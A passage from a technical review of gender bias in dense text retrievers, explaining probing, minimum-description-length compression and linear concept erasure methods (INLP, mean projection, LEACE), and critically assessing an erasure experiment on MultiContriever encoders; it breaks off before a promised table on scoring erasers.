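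Using marked passages as negatives would also be a useful test for gender bias. If annotators marked passages with male words more often, the positives and negatives would then have the same surplus of male words. A fall in the ranker's preference for male wording would suggest that the judgments were a source of that preference, whereas the strongly gendered negatives in the earlier experiment could reduce skew from any source.

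Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, used a still more controlled design, again for a different bias. They trained each of eight pre-trained models on four separate sets of about 41,000 examples. The sets had the same mix of document lengths but differed in whether the answer came at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or equally often in each place. All eight models came to favour the position most common in their training set, although they started with different tendencies.

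A version for gender could use three training sets, in which the relevant passages are all about men, all about women, or half about each. Only the gender words would differ between the sets. If the swap difference follows the training set in every model, the training pairs are enough to determine its direction. If some models still score male wording higher after balanced training, pre-training is a likely source.

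Measuring gender bias right after pre-training is harder, because the network is still a poor retriever. If it ranks documents almost at random, its results will have about the same gender mix as the corpus. The gender skew of its results could then rise during later training simply because the network learns to rank documents using information it encoded during pre-training, including gender associations.

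## How gender is measured in an embedding and erased from it

Researchers can erase gender from an encoder's embeddings and rank the documents again without retraining the encoder. To do this, they need a way to measure how much information about gender an embedding contains, and a way to remove it without changing the rest.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as gender, from embeddings. To build one, researchers collect texts about people whose gender they know, such as biographies, and embed them without training the encoder further. They train the probe on the embeddings of some texts and test it on the others. If it does much better than always guessing the more common gender, the embeddings contain information about gender.

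The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds the products, and predicts one gender if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how clearly embeddings encode a property, because a probe with enough examples can memorise. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) compared two probes on ELMo, an older language model. One predicted each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on), and the other predicted a tag drawn at random for each word in the vocabulary. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probes got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. The probe for random tags had memorised the tag of each word, so its higher accuracy did not show that the embeddings encoded those tags more clearly than parts of speech. A gender probe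 could similarly memorise which first names belong to women.

### Counting bits

Voita and Titov's alternative, minimum description length probing, also measures how hard the property is to learn. In their setup, a sender knows the gender of every person in a set of biographies, and a receiver has only the embeddings. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the genders.

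Without a probe, n labels from K classes cost

uniform codelength = n · log₂ K

which is one bit per label for two genders. With a probe, the two sides work through the data in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the labels of the first block at full price.
2. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label costs 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits at p = 0.1.
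4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

With t₁ for the size of the first block, the total is

online codelength = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where the sum covers all labels after the first block. The measure of extractability is then

compression = uniform codelength / online codelength

A compression of 1 means that the probe did not shorten the code for the gender labels. Suppose two hypothetical encoders, A and B, embed 800 biographies, half of them about women.

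| Biographies | Probe trained on | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The uniform codelength is 800 bits. The online codelength is 100 + 50 + 50 + 40 = 240 bits for A and 100 + 90 + 120 + 40 = 350 bits for B, so the compression is 3.3 for A and 2.3 for B. The final probes perform equally well, but the probe for A needed fewer examples to reach that level, so gender is easier to extract from A.

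In the ELMo case, the real tags took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, so codelength put them in the right order. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten versions of the probe. On the lowest layer, accuracy put the tags in the wrong order for eight of the ten versions, and codelength did so for none.

They also tried the variational code, which also counts the information needed to transmit the probe itself. Training with this code prunes the probe. When probing the lowest layer, its two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two codes agreed in these experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the variational code gave much looser estimates. The online code is also easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe.

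Compression values from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the first block and on class balance. The first block is always encoded without compression, so the compression in the invented example could never exceed 8. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, so their limit was 1,000. In the Wikipedia biographies that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used as a second dataset, 85% of the labels were male. A probe that learned only this proportion would need 0.61 bits per label, so compression would be about 1.6 even if the embeddings contained no gender information.

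### Where encoders store gender

An encoder such as BERT passes a text through a series of layers, each of which transforms the vectors from the layer below. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measured the compression of gender at every layer of several encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and Jina Embeddings, which is popular for retrieval. The study used about 396,000 short biographies from the web, labelled by gender and occupation.

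In all the encoders, gender became less extractable over the earlier layers, at one point less so than in a copy of the network with random weights. Extractability then rose steeply and peaked in the final layer, with a compression of 23.5 for the smaller version of BERT and 23.1 for the larger. (The paper inverts the ratio that defines compression, but its values fit the usual definition.) A probe would reach a compression of 23.5 if it gave the correct gender a probability of 97% throughout. The peak matters for retrieval because bi-encoders usually build their embeddings from the final layer.

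Training can change these values a great deal. When the larger BERT was trained from the start on text with altered gender words, its final-layer compression was 12.0. Applying the same treatment to the finished model lowered it only to 20.3. Fine-tuning the encoders to predict occupations also lowered compression, often below that of random networks, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that training BERT models as retrievers raised it.

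Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call a layer biased if gender can clearly be extracted better from it than from the same layer of a random network. I would not call such a layer biased in retrieval, and their measurements don't depend on that definition. The biographies contain words such as "she" and "his", and an encoder that kept no trace of these words could not find biographies of women when a user asks for them.

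### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that a system uses what the probe detects. In the earlier invented nursing example, a probe could read gender without error from the second number of each document embedding. But with the query at (3, 0), the two texts scored the same, because the query's 0 gives that number no weight.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses the properties encoded in its embeddings. They erased a property from the embeddings and measured whether BERT became worse at its main task, predicting words, as it should if the property mattered for that task. The table shows results for four of their six properties, all from BERT's final layer, with accuracy in per cent.

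| Property | Most common answer | Probe | Word prediction before | Word prediction after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

The probes for phrase boundaries were about 25 points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, but erasing the boundaries didn't lower word-prediction accuracy at all. The probe for names beat that baseline by only 7 points, yet erasing names lowered word-prediction accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property lowered word-prediction accuracy.

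In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which makes the task easy and may leave little for phrase boundaries to contribute. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing as many random directions lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT probably uses phrase boundaries somewhat when predicting a hidden word, though far less than a probe's 85% accuracy might suggest. Elazar and colleagues also point out that an earlier layer may already have used the information before it reaches the last layer.

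### Erasing gender from two documents

The same test works for a ranker, with the order of the documents in place of word prediction. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and this time the first carries gender, with positive values for female. A query and two documents have the embeddings

q = (0.6, 0.8),  d₁ = (0.5, 0.6),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.9)

The query might be "career opportunities nurse", with d₁ a text about women and d₂ a text about men that answers the query better. The scores are

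q · d₁ = 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.78

q · d₂ = 0.6 · (−0.5) + 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.42

so the women's text ranks first. To erase gender, set the first number to zero in all three vectors. The scores become

0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72

and the men's text ranks first. Gender in the embeddings was therefore a cause of the original order.

In real embeddings, no single number stands for gender. It lies along one or more directions that mix many numbers, and the erasure methods differ mainly in how they find these directions. Once they have a direction w, scaled to length 1, they can remove it with an orthogonal projection:

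Px = x − (w · x) w

The product w · x measures how far the embedding x extends along w. Subtracting that multiple of w from x leaves a vector perpendicular to w. In the two-document example, w is (1, 0).

One way to find w is to use word pairs such as "she" and "he", as in the measure of stereotype reinforcement. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, did this for 19 embedding models and found that two directions often separated such pairs considerably better than one. Hand-picked pairs also miss much of the gender information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed ten directions from word embeddings, each the difference between the two words of a pair. A linear classifier could still sort words by gender association with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after they removed ten directions learned from labelled data instead.

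### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues learned those directions with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, and take its weights as the direction w.
2. Project every embedding so that nothing is left along w. The classifier now gives the same output for every text. (The vectors to which its weights assign zero form its nullspace, hence the name.)
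3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the more common gender.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, because the projected embeddings no longer vary along them. The projections therefore combine into one orthogonal projection, a matrix P that researchers can apply to any embedding.

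In the main test on word embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues used the 7,500 words with the strongest male association, the 7,500 with the strongest female association and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier could tell the male words from the female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can use, so gender can remain in nonlinear combinations of the embedding's numbers.

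The many rounds are a drawback because each removes a direction that may also carry other information. INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weights don't necessarily point along the line between the average male and average female embeddings. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains that a support vector machine, the type of classifier INLP often uses, depends mainly on the texts near the boundary between the genders. If its direction is 60 degrees away from the line between the two averages, removing it leaves 87% of the distance between them, and the next classifier can use that.

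### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead remove the line between the averages itself:

1. Compute the average embedding of the texts about women, μ_f, and of the texts about men, μ_m.
2. Take the difference δ = μ_f − μ_m.
3. Remove this direction from every embedding:

x − [ (δ · x) / (δ · δ) ] δ

After mean projection, the averages of the two classes coincide. On the word embeddings from *Null It Out*, a single projection reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy, while INLP typically needed 10 to 15 rounds. In the experiments of Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*), mean projection removed 12 directions for the 12 part-of-speech classes, while INLP removed 240.

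A few outlier embeddings can shift one average, and the projection may then remove a direction that is only weakly related to gender in most texts.

### LEACE

Mean projection can also remove more than it has to. If nursing texts tend to have high values along δ whatever the gender of their subject, setting the component along δ to zero erases part of the topic. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method, least-squares concept erasure, that makes the averages coincide with the smallest possible change to the embeddings, measured by the mean squared distance. Its steps are:

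1. Subtract the average of all embeddings, μ.
2. Whiten the result, which means rescaling it with a matrix W so that the numbers have equal variance and no correlation with one another.
3. Remove the directions in which the whitened embeddings correlate with gender.
4. Undo the whitening and add μ back.

These steps combine into a closed formula, so there is nothing to train:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_g W (x − μ)

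Here P_g projects onto the gender-related directions of the whitened embeddings, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For two genders, and with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [ v · (x − μ) / (v · δ) ] δ,  where v = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE therefore moves each embedding along the same line δ as mean projection, but by a different amount. The vector v accounts for how the numbers in the embeddings vary together, so it gives less weight to differences along δ that the rest of the embedding already explains.

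In an invented example, four texts each have an embedding of two numbers. The second number is the topic value, which is 1 for nursing and −1 for engineering. The first number is the topic value plus 1 for women or minus 1 for men.

| Text | Original | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, women | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Nursing, men | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Engineering, women | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
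| Engineering, men | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Mean projection and LEACE both make the embeddings of women's and men's texts on a topic identical. Mean projection deletes the first number, while LEACE replaces it with the value expected from the topic alone. The mean squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

### What the guarantee covers

After LEACE, no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess that ignores the embedding. The proof is short. Let the classifier's output be b + w · x, and let the loss be convex, as the usual training losses are. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average output (Jensen's inequality). With μ_z for the average embedding of gender z,

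average loss for gender z ≥ loss(b + w · μ_z, z)

Since μ_f and μ_m are equal after erasure, b + w · μ_z is the same number for both genders. A constant guess of this number does at least as well.

*LEACE* also proves the converse, that if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on such losses, the averages must be equal. Mean projection therefore has the same guarantee, although its inventors had not proved it. INLP lacks this guarantee if it stops while the averages still differ slightly.

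The guarantee applies to a classifier's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose that along some direction four texts about women have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four texts about men have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are 0, yet a classifier that labels positive values as female is right for six of the eight texts.

For a fixed query, the score q · d is a weighted sum of the numbers in the document embedding. After erasure from the documents, texts about women and texts about men therefore have the same average score for every query. But users see only the top of the list, where the two groups can still differ. If the eight values above were scores, a text about a man would come first and texts about women would take the next three places.

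The averages are also computed over a whole set of texts, so they will differ a little for new texts and possibly a lot within one topic. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among nurses. *LEACE* tested erasure on biographies, using a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT embeddings. The classifier's success rates for women and men in the same profession typically differed by 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after it. The difference rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings.

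### Erasing from one side only

It seems natural to erase gender from only the documents, then from only the queries, and see which removes the bias. For dot-product scores and an orthogonal projection, this cannot work, because the two tests always give the same result. An orthogonal projection matrix is symmetric (Pᵀ = P), and applying it twice is the same as applying it once (PP = P). So

(Pq) · (Pd) = qᵀPᵀPd = qᵀPPd = qᵀPd = q · (Pd)

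By the same argument, both sides equal (Pq) · d. Erasing gender from the documents, the query or both therefore gives the same scores and rankings. In the example, the original query (0.6, 0.8) and the erased document (0, 0.6) score 0.48, the same as when both are erased.

The reason is that gender enters the score as a product. For a single direction w,

q · d − q · (Pd) = (w · q)(w · d)

which is 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30 for d₁ and 0.6 · (−0.5) = −0.30 for d₂. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole term. An erasure test can therefore show that gender in the embeddings affects a ranking, but not whether the query embeddings or the document embeddings are at fault.

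Researchers can learn more by looking at the two factors separately. A document about women should differ from one about men along w so that the system can serve users who ask for either. A query that mentions no gender does not need to extend along w, and if it does, the ranker will favour one gender among otherwise equal documents.

The identity holds for INLP and mean projection if researchers apply the same matrix to queries and documents. It fails for cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. As *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes, each projection shortens the embeddings, especially those with a large gender component. The identity also fails for LEACE, whose matrix is generally not symmetric. The table gives the scores of d₁ and d₂ in each case, using the LEACE formula from the four nursing and engineering texts.

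| Gender erased from | Projection, dot product | Projection, cosine | LEACE, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 / 0.42 | 1.00 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.42 |
| Documents only | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 1.26 |
| Query only | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.32 |
| Both | 0.48 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.44 |

With cosine similarity, erasing gender from the documents only always gives the same order as erasing it from both the query and the documents, because the query's length affects all documents equally. Erasing it from the query only can give a different order, because the documents keep their original lengths. If a system scales its embeddings to length 1 before the projection and doesn't rescale them afterwards, it compares dot products, so all three methods give the same order.

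When LEACE erases gender from the query alone, the women's text stays in first place. LEACE changes the query's first number from 0.6 to 0.8, the value predicted from the topic, so the gender of the unerased documents still affects the scores. Average scores are guaranteed to be equal only if gender is erased from the documents. A difference between the two one-sided tests therefore reflects how LEACE and cosine similarity work, and is not evidence that the bias began on one side.

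## What happens to retrieval when gender is erased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether gender information in an encoder causes a performance gap between queries about women and queries about men. They used INLP, which removes one gender direction after another from the embeddings. Retrieval got worse for queries that depend on gender, but the gap did not change. They concluded that the bias comes from the queries or the corpus. The experiment is good evidence that the erased information did not cause the gap, but the encoder could still have caused it in another way.

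### Twenty-five versions of one encoder

Two encoders trained on the same data can differ in quality and in bias, because training starts from random weights and goes through the text in random order. To allow for this, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues started from the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT that differ only in these random choices. They trained each one for 500,000 steps with Contriever's method of matching chunks of the same document, using text drawn half from Wikipedia and half from CCNet, a collection of web pages.

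One of the 25 encoders trained normally but failed as a retriever. Its NDCG@10, on a 0–100 scale, was between 2 and 20 on every test dataset, while the other encoders scored above 60 on several. Retraining it gave the same result. Its embeddings were about 1.5 times as long as those of the other encoders, but the researchers did not find out why. They excluded it from their analysis because it retrieved poorly in general, not because of its results on gender, so the exclusion should not distort the erasure test.

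The researchers then measured how easily gender could be extracted from the embeddings of web biographies. Compression, their measure of this, was 4 to 12 points higher in the retrievers than in the BERT models they started from, a rise of 9% to 47%. The retrievers all scored near 37, which a probe would reach if it always gave the correct gender a probability of about 98%. The size of the rise therefore depended mostly on the starting score, which must have been between about 25 and 34.

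Occupation also became easier to extract, by 19% to 38%, and the ratio of gender compression to occupation compression fell. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that a network tends to rely on whichever cue is easiest to learn, so they expected the retrievers to be slightly less likely than BERT to use gender as a substitute for occupation.

### Extractability and the quality of results

If gender information helps an encoder find documents, the encoders from which gender is easiest to extract should retrieve best. The researchers tested this on BEIR, a benchmark that combines datasets for question answering, fact-checking and other retrieval tasks. On most datasets, gender compression and NDCG@10 were not significantly correlated across the 24 encoders.

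The four correlations reported as significant range from −0.41 to 0.42. They are weak evidence because, with 24 encoders, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. One of the four is only 0.31, and a few of the others could be due to chance because so many datasets were tested.

The correlation was strong on the gendered queries of NQ-gender and absent on the control queries, which are about people but don't mention gender. This suggests that gender information helps only for gendered queries.

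But the encoders differed very little in compression. In the charts of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compression ranges from about 36.5 to 38, which corresponds to average probabilities of 98.12% and 98.19% for the correct gender. NDCG@10 on the gendered queries ranges from about 15 to 19. I doubt that such a small difference in extractability caused a four-point difference in retrieval quality. Something else that varied between the encoders may have affected both, which is a good reason to intervene on gender directly.

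### The erasure test

The researchers used INLP to learn a projection P and applied it to both the query and document embeddings before computing the scores. They do not state which texts they used to learn P, but it was probably the web biographies, since they had already trained probes on them. Learning P from biographies could be a problem for the documents, because Wikipedia passages may express gender differently. It would be less of a problem for the short queries, because removing a direction from the document embeddings alone already removes its effect on a dot product.

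| Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Gender compression | About 37 | 1.4 |
| NDCG@10, control queries | About 19 or higher | No change |
| NDCG@10, gendered queries | About 15 to 19 | About 5 points lower |
| Gap between queries about women and men | Present | No change |

A compression of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct gender, so little gender information was left. The loss of 5 points is large, between a quarter and a third of the original score. Erasure would hurt queries that depend on gender, such as the paper's example "Who was the first female prime minister of Finland?" Without gender, its embedding is nearly the same as that of the query about the first male prime minister, so passages about men can score as high as the right answer.

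The control queries show that erasure did not damage the embeddings in general. They are also consistent with the idea that a query with no gender word has only a small component along the gender directions, so erasure removes little from it.

The researchers show the performance gap only in a bar chart and never give its size or direction in the text. Their proposed explanations are that articles about women are less informative and that queries about women are harder, which implies that the encoders did worse on those queries. The gap could have gone the other way, since Gor and colleagues found that a question-answering system did better on questions about women from the same Google data.

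They report that erasure lowered the scores for both groups by equivalent amounts, but a modest change in the gap would have been hard to detect. If the comparison used the roughly 416 queries that restrict the answer's gender, 59% of them about women, it covered about 245 queries about women and 170 about men. Suppose the effect of erasure on single queries had a standard deviation of 20 points. The change in the gap would then have a standard error of about 2 points, so a true change of 3 points could easily have been missed. Averaging over 24 encoders doesn't solve this, because they all answered the same queries.

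The same loss in points is also a larger proportional loss for the group of queries that starts with the lower score. If scores fell from 19 to 14 for queries about men and from 15 to 10 for queries about women, the gap would still be 4 points, but the scores would have fallen by 26% and 33% respectively.

### Why erasure reduced bias in classification

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the gap to shrink because of an earlier study of classifiers, by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. That study trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict people's occupations from their biographies. It did not erase gender from finished embeddings but changed the training biographies in three ways:

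- Scrubbing removed first names and words such as "she" and "husband".
- Subsampling dropped biographies until each occupation had as many women as men.
- Oversampling repeated biographies to reach the same balance.

Orgad and colleagues measured bias by taking the difference between the classifier's success rates for women and for men in each occupation, then correlating these differences with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means that the classifier does relatively well on women in mostly female jobs and on men in mostly male ones. The researchers then kept the trained encoder fixed and retrained only the final classification layer on the original biographies.

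| Training biographies | Gender compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Scrubbing removed most of the extractable gender information but reduced this measure of bias only slightly. Another measure, the gap between women and men in how reliable the classifier's predictions are, fell by about half. Subsampling, by contrast, reduced bias a great deal but left gender almost as extractable as before. Retraining the last layer brought most of the bias back. Orgad and colleagues call such a reduction superficial because the encoder still supplies the information that a biased classifier can use.

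The link was closer in their second task, which was to decide whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence. Adding gender-swapped sentences to the training data lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50. The difference in performance between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it fell from 6.6 to 2.3 points.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues overstate the contrast between these results and the retrieval experiment when they summarise the results as showing that less gender information meant less bias. They also report repeating the earlier study with INLP and finding equivalent results, but they give no figures.

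Occupation classification and retrieval also use gender differently. A person's gender is never part of the correct answer about their occupation, so a classifier can use it only as a stereotype. In a query about the first female prime minister, however, gender is part of what the user wants to know. Removing gender takes away a useful cue from queries about both women and men, and there is no particular reason to expect fairer results.

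### What an unchanged gap rules out

Gender enters a dot product as a separate term. With g for the part of each embedding along the erased directions and r for the remainder, the score is

s(q, d) = g(q) · g(d) + r(q) · r(d)

The first product is positive when the query and the document match in gender and negative when they don't. INLP removes it and leaves the second unchanged.

Let R_f and R_m be the quality of the results for queries about women and men when only the remainder counts, and let G_f and G_m be what each group gains from the gender product. Then

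gap before erasure = (R_f − R_m) + (G_f − G_m)

gap after erasure = R_f − R_m

If matching gender helps both groups equally, G_f equals G_m, and erasure lowers both scores without changing the gap.

An invented example has five queries about men and five about women. A query succeeds if the relevant passage outscores its strongest competitor, and matching gender adds 2 points to the relevant passage's lead for every query.

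| Queries | Lead from the remainder alone | Successes before erasure | Successes after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About men | 4, 2, 1, −1, −4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| About women | 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The performance gap is one query in five both before and after gender is erased, and all of it comes from the information that remains. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found this pattern, so within the statistical limits of their result, the linear gender directions do not cause the gap.

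However, an encoder that uses gender equally well for everyone would not necessarily show equal gains for queries about men and women. Suppose ten passages fit a topic equally well, eight about men and two about women, and only one of them answers the query. A ranker that ignores gender puts the right passage first 10% of the time. One that matches gender perfectly does so 50% of the time for a query about a woman and 12.5% of the time for a query about a man. Erasing gender would then lower the success rate by 40 percentage points for queries about women and by 2.5 for queries about men.

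When a corpus has more text about men, matching gender should help queries about women more. The equal losses for queries about men and women could mean that the competing passages for NQ-gender are fairly balanced, perhaps because many of the queries ask about film roles. They could also mean that the encoders use gender less effectively for queries about women. Researchers could test these explanations by counting the competing passages about men and about women for each relevant passage, then comparing the losses for queries with similar counts.

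The result also applies only to the performance gap. An encoder can score the male version of a text higher for neutral queries without any loss of NDCG, and Chen and colleagues say it is well documented that bi-encoders tend to score male documents higher.

### How the encoder could still cause the gap

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues infer from the unchanged gap that the bias comes from the corpus, the queries or both. They cite Sun and Peng's work on Wikipedia as a reason to suspect the articles. They limit the claim to their dataset when they present the result, but Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024), in *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, extends it to question-answering benchmarks for retrieval in general. One kind of encoder and one set of English queries are too little evidence for a claim that broad.

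The inference also omits a third possibility, because the remainder r(q) · r(d) depends on the encoder as well as on the texts. Suppose a user searches for a female astronomer who discovered comets, and the corpus has passages about Caroline Herschel, who did, and Mary Somerville, who didn't. An encoder trained on few texts about women in astronomy might give the two passages almost the same embedding. Gender adds the same amount to both scores, so erasing it leaves the passages just as hard to tell apart.

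Such imprecision would be a fault in the embeddings, possibly caused by the training data. The Wikipedia text used to train these encoders dates from 2019, when at most about a fifth of the biographies were about women. It is unknown whether this made the encoders less precise about women, but what an encoder has learned can affect a performance gap. Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022) narrowed the gap on MS MARCO by retraining the ranker without changing the queries or the corpus. They did not try erasure, so their experiment doesn't show whether erasure would also have narrowed the gap.

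*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. It treats an embedding as the sum of its content, a known unwanted property, unknown unwanted properties and noise. The score for two embeddings is the product of two such sums. Linear erasure removes the terms that involve the known property, but the unknown properties still affect the score, and the erasure may change the content terms. If an encoder blurs the differences between women, the blurring is part of how it represents content, and an eraser cannot find it from labels that mark texts as male or female.

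Nonlinear traces of gender can also survive erasure. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier still identified gender from GloVe word vectors with 96% accuracy after LEACE erasure. This result does not show whether such traces affect rankings.

The 24 encoders could also be used to test whether the encoder contributes to the gap between queries about women and men. Their NDCG@10 on Natural Questions ranged from about 19 to 26, and the encoder that scored best there scored worst on FiQA, a set of financial questions, so chance in training affects which queries an encoder handles well. If the gender gap also differed between encoders by more than sampling error, the encoder would have to be part of the cause, because all 24 were tested on the same queries and corpus. A similar gap in all 24 would be less conclusive, because they also share their training text.

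### Erasing from earlier layers

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues erased gender from the finished embeddings, after the encoder had used it to process the text. Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, show why it matters which layer a property is erased from. They tested six properties, none of them gender, in TCT-ColBERT, a 12-layer bi-encoder. For each property and each layer, they learned a projection that removed the property, applied it at that layer, let the remaining layers run, and measured ranking quality (NDCG) on standard test queries.

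| Property removed | Effect on retrieval |
|---|---|
| BM25 score and importance of single words | Largest at layers 9 and 10 |
| Type of question | Largest around layers 10 and 11 |
| Names of people, places etc. | Harmful at almost any layer |
| Similarity of meaning | No substantial effect |
| Which words refer to the same person or thing | No substantial effect |

For most of the properties that mattered, removal from the last layer had only a small effect. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the encoder uses these properties in the upper layers and then transforms or combines them, so removing the original property after that changes little. General damage from the projections is a less likely explanation, because damage at an early layer would pass through more layers, yet early removal mostly did little harm. Removing random directions instead had little effect on what probes could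 detect in the embeddings.

The MultiContrievers used the gender information in their final embeddings, since removing it there lowered scores by 5 points. But gender may also have influenced other parts of the embedding in earlier layers. For example, an encoder might use "she" at layer 9 to give less weight to a person's scientific work and more to family life. The final embedding of a text about a woman scientist would then contain less about science, and removing the gender directions would not restore it. The gap would remain after erasure even though the encoder's use of gender had caused it.

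To test this, researchers could erase gender at each layer of the MultiContrievers and measure the gap on NQ-gender again. If erasure at layer 9 narrowed the gap and erasure at layer 12 did not, the encoder's use of gender in earlier layers would be a likely cause. They would also need to run the control queries at every layer, because worse retrieval overall could also narrow the gap.

### Newer encoders

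No published study appears to have repeated this erasure test on the 2025 and 2026 retrieval encoders built from large language models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose Contriever because it was downloaded far more often than other popular retrievers, and they caution that their results may not hold for other designs. Newer encoders could give different results because many have longer embeddings, which leave more room for gender to spread over several directions, and some learn from training pairs that a language model wrote.

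The closest work on gender is *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which erased gender from the embeddings of several language models but tested profession prediction instead of retrieval. After erasure, classifiers using a DeepSeek model's embeddings identified gender correctly only 57% of the time but professions 76% of the time. With a LLaMA model, the figures were 63% and 81%. Much of the information about a person's work can therefore survive the removal of most gender information, so a retrieval test on such models is feasible.

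Fan and colleagues did test similarity search, but they erased a text's language or source. Most of their ten encoders are newer than Contriever, though none is built from a large language model. Erasure often improved the results sharply. In one test, they used German and French summaries of Swiss court cases to search for the same case's summary in the other language. One multilingual encoder ranked the right summary first 18% of the time before erasure and 75% after it. Removing language helps because it is irrelevant to whether two summaries describe the same case, whereas removing gender hurts a query that asks for a woman. They also note that earlier work on multilingual retrieval had mixed results with the same method, possibly because erasure works less well for matching a short query to a long document than for matching two documents of the same kind.

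## Why an erasure result can mislead

An erasure test is reliable only if the erasure is complete, meaning that little gender information remains, and selective, meaning that other information is unchanged. If too much gender information remains, the ranking may stay the same even though gender affects it, and if the erasure alters other information, the ranking may change for reasons unrelated to gender.

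### Scoring an eraser

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) scored several interventions on BERT for completeness and selectivity. BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The interventions changed what the final layer encoded about whether the subject was singular or plural, and were supposed to leave the same information about the other noun unchanged.

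To score the results, the researchers trained new probes on separate sentences in which the numbers of the two nouns were unrelated. Let p be the probability that such a probe gives to "singular" after the intervention. For a property with two values, their formulas reduce to

completeness of a removal = average of 1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|

completeness of a flip = average probability of the opposite value

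Selectivity is 1 if the probe's probabilities for the other noun stay the same, and 0 if they change as much as possible. The table shows each method at the setting with the best balance of the two scores.

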